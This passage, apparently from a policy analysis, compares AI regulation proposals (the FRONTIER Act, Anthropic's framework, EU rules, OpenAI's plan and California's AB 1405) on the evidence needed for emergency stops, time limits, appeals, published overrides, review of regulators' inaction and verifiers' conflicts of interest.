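**Evidence.** The law should specify what evidence justifies a stop, because a low bar would interrupt safe work and a high one would let dangerous work continue. The FRONTIER Act partly does this. Officials must first apply any methods the secretary has published for judging the risk, and they must give written reasons for a final order. But the bill defines "imminent" loosely enough to weaken these rules. Anthropic lists four grounds for action but does not define a "significant" risk. The EU sets a stricter test for requests to reduce a risk than for withdrawals.

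**Time limits.** An emergency stop should be short, and only an independent body should be able to extend it. The FRONTIER Act sets limits of 45 and 90 days, but the secretary who issues an order can also renew it. In Anthropic's framework, an emergency measure would lapse unless a court upheld it, but the framework sets no deadline. Combining the bill's time limits with the framework's court approval would meet both requirements. A licence refusal does not expire, so a licensing law would need a deadline for the agency to reconsider.

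**A fast appeal.** Anthropic proposes expedited court review. The FRONTIER Act would provide a quick hearing, but the Commerce Department would be judging its own order. EU courts are independent of the Commission, but they may not rule before the model loses its lead over competitors. Thomas's version of the Standards Body includes an appeal process, but Hassabis's essay does not.

**Published overrides.** When someone overrules a warning, the public should be able to see who did it and why. OpenAI's plan comes close for developers, who would have to publish CAISI's findings and their response, but not the name of the person who approved the release. Anthropic would require each developer to name the officer responsible for its safety framework, who may not be the person who approves a release. The FRONTIER Act requires the secretary to publish final orders, but not to explain why a verifier's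 referral was rejected.

**Review of decisions not to act.** Rosenbacke and colleagues use the Swiss bank Credit Suisse to show the danger of a regulator's decision not to act. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about the bank for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. None of the AI proposals clearly requires a review of such decisions. The EU comes closest, because its scientific panel can issue a formal alert, although the Commission may decline to act on it. The FRONTIER Act requires a report to Congress twice a year on the orders the secretary has issued. If the report also had to include the referrals the secretary turned down, it would be much harder for the secretary to ignore a verifier quietly.

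**Limits on conflicts of interest.** Supervisors should have fixed terms, declare their interests and wait before taking a job with a developer. Anthropic suggests a waiting period for evaluators but leaves it optional. The FRONTIER Act calls for verifiers to check their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest but has no waiting period. California's AB 1405 bars auditors from discussing jobs with a company they are auditing, but only until the audit ends. The EU's scientific panel has fixed terms and published interests, but its members only advise.

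Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that many people qualified for this work have worked for an AI company or will do so later. A long waiting period would make verifiers more independent but could make it harder for them to recruit. A security specialist might never join a verifier if they could not work for any of the five largest developers for two years after leaving it.
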